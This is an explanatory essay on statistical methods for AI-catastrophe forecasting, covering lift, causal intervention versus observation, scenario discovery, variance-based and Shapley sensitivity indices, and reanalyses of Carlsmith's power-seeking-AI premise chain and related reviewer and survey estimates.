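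The lifts of an event and its absence, weighted by their probabilities, also have to average 1. In the example, the absence of the event has a lift of 0.5, and 20% × 3 + 80% × 0.5 = 1. A common event therefore can't have a high lift, even if it is necessary for the outcome. The catastrophe Carlsmith describes can't happen unless APS systems become feasible, but their feasibility has a probability of 65%, so its lift is only 1.54.

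At the other end of his chain, the loss of power by nearly all of humanity has a 5.4% chance and a lift of 18.5. Each event in a chain has at least as high a lift as the one before, because it can only happen if all the earlier ones have. A list of events ranked by lift therefore tends to put something close to the outcome itself at the top. Such a ranking can show that a catastrophe is much more likely once AI has disempowered everyone, but that is obvious without a causal map. It makes more sense to compare events that would happen at about the same time, or to consider only those that people could observe while they can still respond.

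### Counting simulated futures

A forecaster with a causal map can estimate lifts by simulation. Each run draws one possible future, settling the events in order, causes before effects, with the probabilities in the map's tables. If N is the number of runs, the estimate is

lift ≈ N × (runs with both) / (runs with the outcome × runs with the event)

Anyone who has saved the runs can use them to calculate the lift of every event on the map without running the model again.

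The estimated lift is noisy if few runs contain both the event and the outcome. With k such runs, the standard error is at most about the lift divided by √k. In the worked example, about 30 of 1,000 runs would contain both, and the estimated lift would usually fall between 2.4 and 3.8. With 10,000 runs, it would usually fall between 2.8 and 3.2.

Lift is much harder to estimate for rare events. Suppose an event and an outcome are independent and each has a 1% chance. In 10,000 runs, each happens about 100 times, and they happen together about once. But there is about an 8% chance that they happen together in three or more runs, which makes the estimated lift around 3 or higher. A forecaster who checks 100 events like this should expect about eight of them to look important by chance.

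One way to guard against this is to look at the lifts that appear by chance in data with no real associations. In *New Probabilistic Interest Measures for Association Rules*, Hahsler and Hornik (2008) simulated shop transactions with no associations between products and used them, along with real data from a grocery, to study how lift behaves. A forecaster can do something similar by shuffling the outcomes among the runs and recalculating all the lifts. Shuffling breaks every connection between the events and the outcome, so a real lift should clearly exceed the largest lifts in the shuffled data.

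The other remedy is to do more runs. If the event and the outcome each have a 1% chance and the true lift is 3, it takes about 333,000 runs to get 100 in which both happen. That many runs is easy for a small network, where the forecaster could calculate the lift exactly anyway, but may be impractical for a slow, detailed simulation.

### Observing an event and bringing it about

The most serious problem is that an event can have a high lift without affecting the outcome, and more runs won't fix this. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments end up in a race to build powerful AI. If they do, there is a 36% chance of an emergency summit and a 9% chance of catastrophe. If they don't, the chances are 4% and 1%. Overall, the summit has a 20% chance and the catastrophe a 5% chance. Suppose also that the summit makes no difference to the risk.

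Anyone who hears that there has been a summit should still become more worried. Nine in ten summits happen in futures with a race, so the chance of catastrophe given a summit is

0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 1% = 8.2%

and the lift is 8.2/5, or 1.64. But if an activist persuaded governments to hold a summit that they wouldn't otherwise have held, the chance of a race would still be 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would be

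0.5 × 9% + 0.5 × 1% = 5%

The race is a common cause of the summit and the catastrophe. As with the idle sprinkler, observing the summit is evidence about whether there is a race, but bringing the summit about is not. Statisticians write the probability of an outcome as P(outcome | event) when the event is observed and as P(outcome | do(event)) when it is brought about. The two calculations differ only in how they weight the cases with and without a race. P(outcome | event) uses the probability of a race given a summit, while P(outcome | do(event)) uses the probability of a race before anyone knows whether there will be a summit.

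An event can even have a lift above 1 when it lowers the risk. In the same example, a treaty could take the place of the summit. It is as likely as the summit was, both with and without a race, but it cuts the risk by a quarter, from 9% to 6.75% with a race and from 1% to 0.75% without. The chance of catastrophe is then 4.6% overall and 6.2% given a treaty, so the treaty has a lift of 1.34. Yet imposing the treaty in every future would lower the risk to 3.75%. A ranking by lift would correctly list the treaty as a warning sign, but anyone who used that ranking to choose what to prevent would prevent the treaty and raise the risk.

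You can use a causal map to calculate the effect of an intervention by forcing the event to happen in every run, ignoring the arrows that point into it, and comparing the result with the original forecast. For the treaty this gives 3.75/4.6, or 0.82, whereas the lift was 1.34. The accuracy of the answer depends on the map. If the forecaster has left the race out, the treaty will look harmful under either calculation.

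Without a map, a forecaster has to work from conditional forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of someone in 2025 who asks whether the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer may well be yes, but only because a bad economy before the election helps the opposition win and then persists. He suggests conditioning the forecast on the state of the economy before the election and on other such factors. If a bad economy in 2027 is still more likely when only the election result differs, the forecast is causal. Ten conditions with two possible values each would give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to forecast but not for an AI model.

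This works only if the forecaster includes all the important common causes, which no one can know for sure. Including the wrong conditions can also mislead. If a treaty reduces risk by slowing a race down, comparing futures in which the race ends up equally fast will hide that benefit.

Causal forecasting skill is hard to test because history happens only once. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free clone of the strategy game Civilization, to avoid this problem. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on as many times as they like, so they can measure the true effect and compare it with the forecast.

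### Scenario discovery

An outcome often depends on several conditions at once, and the lifts of single events may not show which combination is dangerous. Scenario discovery is a method for finding such combinations in a large set of simulation runs. Bryant and Lempert set it out in 2010 for decisions about the distant future where nobody can agree on the probabilities. Bryant's *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (2009) describes the method's purpose as finding the states of the world in which a policy performs poorly.

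The analyst runs the model many times with different inputs and marks the runs of interest, such as those where the policy fails. An algorithm then looks for a "box", meaning a range for each of a few inputs, that contains many of the marked runs and few others. The usual choice is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM:

1. Start with a box that contains every run.
2. For each input, consider cutting a thin slice off the top or bottom of its range.
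3. Make the cut that leaves the highest proportion of marked runs in the box.
4. Repeat until the box is as small as the analyst allows.
5. Try widening the final box slightly, in case an earlier cut went too far.

The result is a series of ever smaller boxes, from which the analyst picks one. Bryant judges them by density, coverage and interpretability. Density is the share of runs in the box that are marked, and coverage is the share of all marked runs that fall inside the box. Interpretability falls as the box restricts more inputs. PRIM chooses its cuts only to increase density, as Kwakkel (2018) points out in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, so the analyst considers coverage and interpretability only afterwards, when choosing a box. Density is P(outcome | box), so dividing it by the share of marked runs in the whole set gives the box's lift.

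EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* reruns the method on Bryant and Lempert's own data, from an energy model with nine uncertain inputs. Of the 882 runs, 89 (10.1%) were of interest.

| Box | Inputs restricted | Runs inside | Density | Coverage | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest box | 6 | 45 | 100% | 51% | 9.9 |
| Box that Bryant and Lempert examined | 4 | 87 | 77% | 75% | 7.6 |
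| Same box with one restriction dropped | 3 | 95 | 72% | 76% | 7.1 |

The smallest box has the highest possible lift because every run in it is of interest, but it misses half of the runs of interest and takes six conditions to describe. The last box is probably the most useful. Its three conditions are a limited supply of biomass, demand that responds weakly to price, and a high price for the backstop to biomass. The algorithm found no second box for the 21 remaining runs of interest.

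Coverage is useful alongside lift for single events too. It is P(event | outcome), or 60% in the worked example, and it equals the lift times the probability of the event. An event with a 0.1% chance and a lift of 10 has a coverage of only 1%, so 99% of the futures that end in the outcome don't involve it.

PRIM tries so many cuts that some will look good by chance. Uncertain Futures' *scenario discovery* lists two checks from Bryant and Lempert. One estimates the probability that PRIM restricted an input by chance. In the energy data, this was about 16% for the cost of cellulosic fuel, so the workbench dropped that restriction. The other check repeats the search on resampled data. The three remaining restrictions appeared in all ten repeats.

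When people can't agree on how likely the inputs are, analysts usually spread the runs evenly over the possible values. The 10.1% therefore reflects how they chose the runs, not the probability that the policy will fail, and the same is true of the lift. The lifts match a particular AI forecast only if the runs follow that forecaster's own probabilities. But if the analyst draws each input independently, the inputs have no common causes inside the model, so observing an input in a certain range and setting it there give the same answer. That isn't true of events further along a causal map.

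### Conditional forecasts of AI catastrophe

People can also give conditional forecasts without a simulation. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey of May and June 2026 lets us calculate lifts for AI progress by 2030. The outcome is an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and all the forecasts are medians.

| Catastrophe by | Overall | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Lift of slow progress | Lift of rapid progress |
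|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% | 0.27 | 3.3 |
| 2050 | 2% | 1% | 5% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2100 | 5% | 2% | 10% | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The lift of rapid progress falls as the deadline moves later. This makes sense if some of the experts think AI will become extremely capable by 2100 in any case, so that what happens by 2030 matters less.

The ceiling on lift can be used to check figures like these. A person who gave all three answers for 2030 could not consistently put the chance of rapid progress above 30%, because 30% of 1% is already the whole 0.3%. The check doesn't strictly apply to the panel, since each median may come from a different person.

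The institute also collects conditional forecasts from AI models for its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard it launched in September 2026. At launch, the four models were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. They were the top scorers on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability, with at most one from each model family. The forecasts run weekly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The dashboard reports the unweighted median of the models' probabilities.

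For the conditional forecasts, each model first predicts the highest score any AI will have on the index in six months, then forecasts the risk if the actual score is higher or lower than its median prediction. On 10 September, the median prediction for March 2027 was 176. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that when each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, its forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. This factor is the lift for faster progress, and it is enough to raise the ensemble's forecast from 0.47% to roughly 0.67%. Lifts must average 1 over all possible scores, so a consistent forecaster who gives high scores a lift above 1 must give at least some other scores a lift below 1.

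The experts' condition was that AI would be at least as capable as the best humans by 2030, which is far more extreme than the models' condition of six months of somewhat faster progress than expected. So the experts' 3.3 for the same deadline doesn't show that AI progress matters more in their forecasts than in the models' forecasts.

Neither figure is an estimate of what would happen if someone deliberately sped AI up. A surprisingly high score in March could be a sign of heavier investment or a more intense race, and both might add to the risk in other ways. This problem matters even more for the forecasts conditional on policy scenarios in AIRO's white paper, because people usually make such forecasts to decide whether to adopt a policy.

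AI models may also handle conditional questions poorly. According to Alexander, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in about late 2025, the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought models were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and they were working on a benchmark to measure the gap.

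## How are links ranked when many are uncertain at once?

Changing one link at a time misses cases where several links are high or low together, such as the combination that gave Carlsmith about 40%.

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses geometry to show which combinations a forecaster misses by changing one link at a time. Suppose a map has three links, and each can lie anywhere in its range. The possible combinations form a cube with the baseline at the centre. Changing one link moves the combination from the centre straight towards a face, by at most half a side. Every combination tried therefore lies within the sphere that just touches the faces, which fills 52% of the cube. The corners, where all three links are at the ends of their ranges, are outside the sphere.

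With more links, a larger share of the space is in the corners, outside the sphere. The sphere fills 8% of the space for six links and about 0.25% for ten. The forecaster explores even less than this, moving only along a few straight lines inside the sphere. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, calls the figure for ten dimensions "a very generous upper bound".

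Saltelli (2016) compares this to "a state of total blindness" about what a model does when its inputs can move freely. That is too harsh for a short chain, because its total is a product and a forecaster can work out the result for any combination of extreme inputs. The objection is much stronger for a branching map with dozens of table entries, because nobody can predict how it behaves by looking at it.

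One-at-a-time analysis is still common in science. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that 34% changed one input at a time, while 41% varied the inputs together. Fewer than one in ten had a clearly linear model, for which changing one input at a time is adequate. Saltelli and colleagues suggest that modellers keep doing it partly because the results are easy to interpret, since if only one input has moved, it must have caused the change. They also suggest that varying everything honestly can produce an embarrassingly wide range of answers.

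### Monte Carlo sampling

The usual way to vary all the links together is Monte Carlo sampling:

1. Give each link a range of plausible probabilities, and say how likely each part of the range is.
2. Draw one probability for each link at random.
3. Compute the outcome probability from those draws.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and look at the spread of the results.

Each run represents one possible set of opinions about the links, rather than one possible future as in the simulation used to estimate lift. A range for a probability can represent different experts' answers, or the figures one person might reach after more thought.

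Suppose a chain has three links. The first has an average probability of 20% and a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so the forecaster is very unsure of it. The second has an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and the third has an average of 80% and a standard deviation of 8 points. If the three uncertainties are independent, the probability of the whole chain averages 8%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

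The spread of the simulated results shows how uncertain the total is, but not which link the uncertainty comes from. Saltelli and colleagues call measuring the spread uncertainty analysis and tracing it to its sources sensitivity analysis, and they found that many papers confuse the two. In medicine, researchers often ran a proper Monte Carlo simulation but still ranked the inputs with a tornado diagram. They could instead have plotted the simulated results against each input, which requires no extra runs.

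### First-order and total indices

A link's variance share is the part of the uncertainty in the outcome probability that comes from that link. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The standard measures of variance share are the Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Write P for the outcome probability, pᵢ for the probability of link i, E for an average and Var for a variance. The two most useful indices are:

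first-order index = Var(E[P | pᵢ]) / Var(P)

total index = E[Var(P | every link except i)] / Var(P)

The first-order index is the fraction of the variance that a forecaster can expect to remove by learning only the true value of link i. The total index is the fraction that would remain, on average, if the forecaster learned every link except i. The total index is larger than the first-order index when link i interacts with other links, meaning that its effect depends on their values. Links in a chain always interact, because a change in one matters more when the others are high.

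For a chain of independent links, both indices have simple formulas. Let mᵢ be the average of link i, cᵢ its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average), and M the product of all the averages.

- The average of P is M, and the average of P² is M² ∏(1 + cⱼ²), where ∏ means the product over all the links. The variance of P is therefore M² (∏(1 + cⱼ²) − 1).
- Once link i is known, the average of P is pᵢ × M/mᵢ. As pᵢ varies, this has a standard deviation of cᵢM and a variance of cᵢ²M².

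Dividing the second variance by the first gives

first-order index = cᵢ² / (∏(1 + cⱼ²) − 1)

The total index has the same denominator, but its numerator is cᵢ² multiplied by (1 + cⱼ²) for each of the other links. In the example, the coefficients of variation are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1:

| Link | Coefficient of variation | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (20% ± 16) | 0.8 | 89% | 93% |
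| Second (50% ± 10) | 0.2 | 6% | 9% |
| Third (80% ± 8) | 0.1 | 1% | 2% |

The first-order indices add up to about 95%, and interactions between links account for the rest. The total indices add up to more than 100% because they count each interaction once for every link involved.

If the forecaster learned the exact value of the first link, the typical uncertainty in the total would fall from 6.8 points to 2.3. Learning both of the others would reduce it only to 6.6. There is little point in debating whether the third link should be 75% or 85% while the first could be anywhere from 5% to 40%.

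Maps with branches usually have no formula this short, but a forecaster can estimate the indices by comparing pairs of runs. A link's first-order index is the correlation between the results of paired runs that share that link's value but have independent draws for all the others. Its total index is half the average squared difference between the results of paired runs that differ only in that link, divided by the variance of the results. The second comparison repeats a one-at-a-time change from thousands of starting points. A standard design needs N × (d + 2) runs for d links, where N is the size of the basic sample. For six links and a sample of 1,000, that is 8,000 runs.

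### When do a few links dominate?

A link's share of the variance in a chain grows with the square of its coefficient of variation, so a link that is three times as uncertain as another, relative to its average, has nine times the first-order index.

Links that are very likely to hold can't be very uncertain in this sense, because a probability with average m has a squared coefficient of variation of at most (1 − m)/m. The coefficient can therefore reach 1.22 for a link that averages 40%, but only 0.23 for one that averages 95%. The links that contribute most to a chain's uncertainty will usually be improbable ones that people know little about.

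For example, suppose the probability of each link in Carlsmith's chain is equally likely to fall anywhere between his figure and the superforecasters' median. Neither side believes exactly this, but it lets us compare each link's share of the variance with its swing over the same range.

| Link | Swing (points) | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone loses power (5% to 40%) | 4.5 | 54% | 62% |
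| Trillion-dollar damage (25% to 65%) | 3.2 | 18% | 23% |
| Loss of power is a catastrophe (40% to 95%) | 3.0 | 15% | 19% |
| Safe systems much harder to build (40% to 58%) | 2.3 | 3% | 4% |
| APS systems feasible (65% to 80%) | 1.2 | 1% | 1% |
| Strong incentives (80% to 90%) | 0.6 | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The swings and the first-order indices put the links in the same order, but the swings make the links look much more equal than they are. The swing for the difficulty of building safe systems is half that of the top link, while its first-order index is an eighteenth as large, partly because variance squares the differences. The swings also started from Carlsmith's figures, which are at the low end of the range for the difficulty link and at the high end for the top one. The same change in percentage points is proportionally larger when it starts from a low figure.

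The shares also depend on the scale used to measure uncertainty. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so measuring uncertainty in the logarithm of the total removes the interactions, and the shares add up to 100%. The top link's share rises from 54% to 66% on that scale. Logarithms are the better choice for someone who cares as much about the difference between 0.1% and 1% as about the difference between 1% and 10%.

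No link dominates if all of them are about equally uncertain. The table shows what happens in a chain of six links with the same coefficient of variation:

| Coefficient of variation | First-order index of each link | Left to interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 13% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 79% |

In the last row, learning any one link would remove only about 3% of the variance. Most of the variance comes from rare cases where several links are high together, and learning one link can't settle whether that will happen. Yet each link has a total index of 41%, so none can safely be ignored.

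Separate routes also share the importance. Five independent routes with a 4% chance each give a total of 18.5%, and removing one lowers it only to 15.1%. If all five estimates have the same standard deviation, each route accounts for about a fifth of the variance in the total. The routes barely interact, because when probabilities are small, the total is close to their sum.

Relative uncertainty matters for links in a chain, while absolute uncertainty matters for separate routes to an outcome. Suppose an event's probability could be either 0.01% or 1%. This uncertainty changes the total by a factor of 100 if the event is a link in a chain, but by at most one percentage point if it is a separate route. The most uncertain number on a map may therefore be the most important or hardly matter, depending on its position.

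A link shared by many routes can still affect the total more than any single route does. Suppose the five routes are open only if developers build very capable AI by some date, which has a 50% chance, and each route then has an 8% chance of leading to the outcome. Each route still has a 4% chance overall, and the total is 17.0%. Closing one route lowers the total to 14.2%, but if nobody builds the AI by that date, the total is zero. Raising the probability of the shared link from 25% to 75% increases the total from 8.5% to 25.6%.

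### Links whose uncertainties move together

The formulas above assume that the errors in different links are independent. Carlsmith's chain allows the events themselves to depend on each other, because each of his figures is conditional on the earlier premises. But the errors in those figures could still be related. If his 65% for feasibility is too low because AI is progressing faster than he expected, some of his later figures could be wrong for the same reason.

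A forecaster might think each link in a two-link chain is equally likely to have a 10% or a 50% chance of holding, for an average of 30%. If the two uncertainties are independent, the chance that both links hold averages 9%, with a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points. If the links are always both at 10% or both at 50%, that chance is either 1% or 25%, so its average rises to 13% and its standard deviation to 12 points.

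The forecaster could have reached 13% without a simulation. The first event happening is evidence that the probabilities are the high ones, so it should raise the chance of the second event from 30% to 43%. Multiplying 30% by 43% gives 13%. A chain of properly conditional probabilities therefore has the right average. People make mistakes when they estimate each link without considering what they would have learned if the earlier links had held.

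This mistake grows quickly with the length of the chain. With six links like these, the chance that all six hold averages 0.07% if the uncertainties are independent and 0.78% if they move together, more than ten times as much. With two separate routes instead of two links, the effect is smaller and is reversed. The chance that at least one happens averages 51% if the uncertainties are independent and 47% if they move together.

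Nuclear engineers call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, advises that the correlation matters when analysts use the same data to estimate the probabilities of two or more events. If a plant has two identical pumps and analysts have misjudged how often that type fails, they are wrong about both. Choi (2017) warns in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* that analysts who ignore the correlation will underestimate both the average risk and its uncertainty.

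The correction to a reactor's total risk has often been very small. According to Choi, this is because many different failures contribute to the total, and because data from the plant itself reduce the number of estimates that share a source. AI forecasts often have neither advantage. A single chain has no other contributors to reduce the effect, and one person's general view of AI may shape every estimate in it.

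Independence is an especially poor assumption for AI capabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that most current risk models assume it, though modellers can rarely justify it. In the paper's example, a system that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

Scores on AI tests support this. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined 96 configurations of leading models that had scores on all 12 benchmarks, which covered areas such as academic knowledge, coding and paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models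 on 10 benchmarks. Both papers used scores from the company Artificial Analysis, so their findings are not entirely independent.

Release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's leading factor, since newer models tend to be better at everything. This part of the correlation matters for forecasts because, if progress is faster than expected, the models of 2030 will resemble those a forecaster expected in 2032, and most of their abilities will be stronger than assumed.

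But capabilities aren't perfectly correlated. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The second figure comes from four models, so it is weak evidence of a decline. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a second component that distinguishes models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

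These results don't show that other kinds of links, such as whether governments will cooperate, are correlated. Some links may be negatively correlated. For example, faster progress could make dangerous systems more likely but also give defenders better tools.

Modelling correlations between the links' errors is laborious because every pair of links might need its own correlation. With n links there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 for Carlsmith's six links and 45 for ten. Jackson and colleagues caution that these extra parameters can be so uncertain that adding them defeats the purpose. It is often simpler to add the common cause to the map. For example, a forecaster could add a variable for the pace of AI progress and estimate each link separately for slow and rapid progress. The remaining errors may then be close enough to independent to ignore their correlations.

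### Shapley effects

Correlation can change the ranking as well as the average. Suppose a chain has one political link and two links about AI capabilities. Measure everything in natural logarithms, so that the total is a sum, and treat the uncertainties as normal distributions, which is a reasonable approximation if the probabilities are well below 100%. The political link has a standard deviation of 1, roughly a factor of 2.7 either way. Each capability link has a standard deviation of 0.7, or a factor of 2. The table compares independent uncertainties with a correlation of 0.9 between the two capability links:

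| | Share if independent | First-order index, correlated | Total index, correlated | Shapley effect, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political link | 51% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Each capability link | 25% | 62% | 3% | 33% |

When the uncertainties are independent, the political link is clearly the most important. When they are correlated, the first-order index ranks either capability link well ahead, because learning about one also reveals most of what there is to know about the other. The total index ranks both far behind, because someone who already knows one capability link has little left to learn from the other. The first-order indices add up to 159% and the total indices to 41%, so neither set can be read as shares of the total uncertainty.

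Shapley effects do. They adapt a rule from game theory for sharing a group's winnings fairly among its members. According to *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022), the statistician Art Owen proposed using the rule for sensitivity analysis in 2014. The calculation has three steps:

1. List every order in which a forecaster could learn the links.
2. For each order, record how much of the variance a link removes when its turn comes.
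3. Average these amounts over all the orders.

In the example, learning one capability link removes 62% of the variance if the forecaster has not yet learned the other, and 3% if they have. Each case occurs in half of the possible orders, so the average is about 33%.

Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 100% (Iooss and Prieur, 2017, *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*). If the links are independent, each link's Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total indices, because the rule divides every interaction equally among the links involved. In the earlier chain with coefficients of variation of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the Shapley effects are 91%, 7% and 2%.

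Their main practical drawback is the amount of computing they need. Six links can be ordered in 720 ways, and ten in about 3.6 million. Analysts can use a random sample of orders, or replace a slow model with a quick approximation. In one test by Iooss and Prieur, an approximation built from 200 runs of the original model gave satisfactory estimates, but the estimates worsened quickly as the approximation became less accurate. A causal map that fits in a spreadsheet is usually fast enough to run without an approximation.

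Shapley effects can also assign importance to an input that the model never uses. Iooss and Prieur consider a model whose result depends on only one input, which is correlated with a second, unused input. If the correlation is 0.8, the unused input has a Shapley effect of 32%. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) calls this behaviour potentially undesirable and proposes a different way of dividing the variance, which gives such inputs no share.

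Whether the credit is a mistake depends on whether the forecaster wants to know what to look up or what to change. A benchmark score might not appear on a map of AI risk, but if it is closely correlated with a capability that does, looking it up is a good way to improve the forecast. Changing the score, for example by training a model on the test's answers, would not change the risk. The same difference between observing an event and causing it makes lift misleading.

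A Shapley effect close to zero is good evidence that a link can be left at a fixed value. Shapley effects are less suitable for choosing which link to learn about first, because they combine what we would learn from a link on its own with what it adds once other links are known. The first-order index is a direct measure for making that choice, even when links are correlated.

### When is changing one link at a time good enough?

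For a single chain, changing one link at a time works better than the geometric argument suggests, provided the forecaster records each change as a ratio. If doubling one link doubles the total and tripling another triples it, doing both multiplies the total by six, whatever the values of the other links. The forecaster can therefore work out the effect of any combination of changes from the separate ones. Adding changes in percentage points doesn't give the combined effect. Raising either of Carlsmith's 40% links to 80% adds 5.1 points to his total, but raising both adds 15.4, which is more than the sum of the separate changes.

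Changing one link at a time is also adequate if all the ranges are narrow, because interactions are small. If one link is far more uncertain than the rest, almost any method will rank it first. Changing one link at a time is less reliable when several links are very uncertain, when their errors are correlated, or when the map has many branches and the forecaster has entered evidence that makes the forecast respond nonlinearly to changes in a link.

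To check a one-at-a-time ranking quickly, the forecaster can take the three links with the largest swings and try all eight combinations of their low and high ends. If each link's effect (measured as a ratio for a chain, or in percentage points for a set of small routes) is about the same whatever the other two are, the ranking is probably sound for independent links. If one link's effect changes a lot or reverses direction, the forecaster should sample all the links together. This check won't detect correlated errors, so the forecaster should also ask whether learning that one of the three figures was wrong would change the other two.

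## Which links do published AI risk models depend on?

Open Philanthropy collected public reviews of Carlsmith's draft report from a dozen people, most of whom gave their own probability for each of his six premises. Their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The reviews date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are too old to use as forecasts, but they still show where careful readers of the same argument disagreed.

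### Carlsmith's reviewers

Nine of the twelve gave a usable figure for every premise.

| Premise | Lowest | Median | Highest | Standard deviation (points) | Share of spread, all nine | Share of spread without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 25% | 65% | 90% | 22 | 1% | 20% |
| Strong incentives | 20% | 80% | 90% | 23 | 9% | 2% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 0.1% | 65% | 80% | 29 | 48% | 25% |
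| Trillion-dollar damage | 10% | 63% | 90% | 28 | 6% | 17% |
| Nearly everyone loses power | 0.5% | 50% | 95% | 32 | 36% | 25% |
| Loss of power is a catastrophe | 50% | 90% | 98% | 17 | 0% | 11% |

The last two columns show each premise's share of the spread in the products of the reviewers' figures, measured in logarithms. A premise's share is the covariance between its logarithm and the product's logarithm, divided by the variance of the product's logarithm.

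The reviewers disagreed most, in percentage points, about whether power-seeking AI would go on to disempower nearly everyone. By ratio, they disagreed most about the difficulty of building safe systems, where the highest estimate is 800 times the lowest, entirely because of Thorstad. He gave that premise 0.1% and disempowerment 0.5%, which together cut his total by a factor of 200,000. Two premises account for 84% of the spread when he is included, but when he is excluded, no premise accounts for much more than a quarter and only the one about incentives is negligible.

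Discarding a considered view just because it is extreme would be wrong. But his answers do little to explain why the other eight disagree with each other. Even without his, the products range from 0.4% to 44%.

People with opposite opinions can also arrive at similar totals. David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace thought APS systems had only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070, but that trillion-dollar damage was 95% likely if the earlier premises held. The engineer put those probabilities at 90% and 10%, expecting warning signs and feedback to prevent serious failures. Learning that APS systems had become feasible would multiply Wallace's total by ten but barely change the engineer's.

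Low estimates of feasibility are much harder to defend now than when the reviewers gave them. If the eight reviewers other than Thorstad all treated feasibility as certain and changed nothing else, their products would range from 1.4% to 57%. The highest would still be about 42 times the lowest, compared with 107 times before, so most of their disagreement would remain.

The six figures don't always account for a reviewer's whole forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo's multiply to 44%, but his stated total was 65%, and no analysis of the six figures can explain the other 21 percentage points. He worried that splitting an argument into stages makes the result too low.

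### A survey of 42 people

In 2022 a health economist who writes as Froolow entered *'Dissolving' AI Risk* in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that wanted to know if its estimates of AI risk were wrong. The essay adapts Carlsmith's chain by assuming that AGI (artificial general intelligence) has been invented, dropping the 2070 deadline, and adding a link to exclude cases in which people deliberately give an AI a catastrophic task. The inputs came from an online survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert.

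| Link, given the ones before | Average, all respondents | Average, experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Nearly everyone permanently loses power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
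| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random respondent's answer separately for each link, then multiplied the answers together. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method to explain why humans see no sign of aliens even though average estimates imply there are plenty.

About half of the simulated chains had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The essay's headline figure is the geometric mean, 1.6%. The results are this lopsided because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four links at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a final link at 100% doesn't raise the total.

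However, the simulation doesn't lower the ordinary average. When the draws are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so the ordinary average should still be close to 18.7%. The gap between 18.7% and 1.6% comes from the choice of average.

This became the main dispute in the essay's comments. A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation, though not on the prize, argued that a betting probability has to be the arithmetic mean. Suppose your chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. You will win 25% of the time, so a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose is worth taking. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9%, which would lead you to turn the bet down. The commenter put the arithmetic mean of the essay's results at 9.65%, while Froolow put it at perhaps 15%. These estimates differ from each other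 and from 18.7%, but all three are at least six times the headline figure.

The commenter was right about betting. Froolow agreed that the choice of average determined whether the essay should change the fund's odds. But Froolow only weakly preferred the geometric mean, and thought the full distribution mattered more than either average.

The distribution is also a problem, because the essay's conclusion that we probably live in a low-risk world treats each simulated chain as a way the world might be. A 10% risk can mean an even chance that the true risk is 9.9% or 10.1%, or a 10% chance that it is 99.1% and a 90% chance that it is 0.1%. Which description is right depends on which facts are already settled, and we can't learn that from a survey of opinions.

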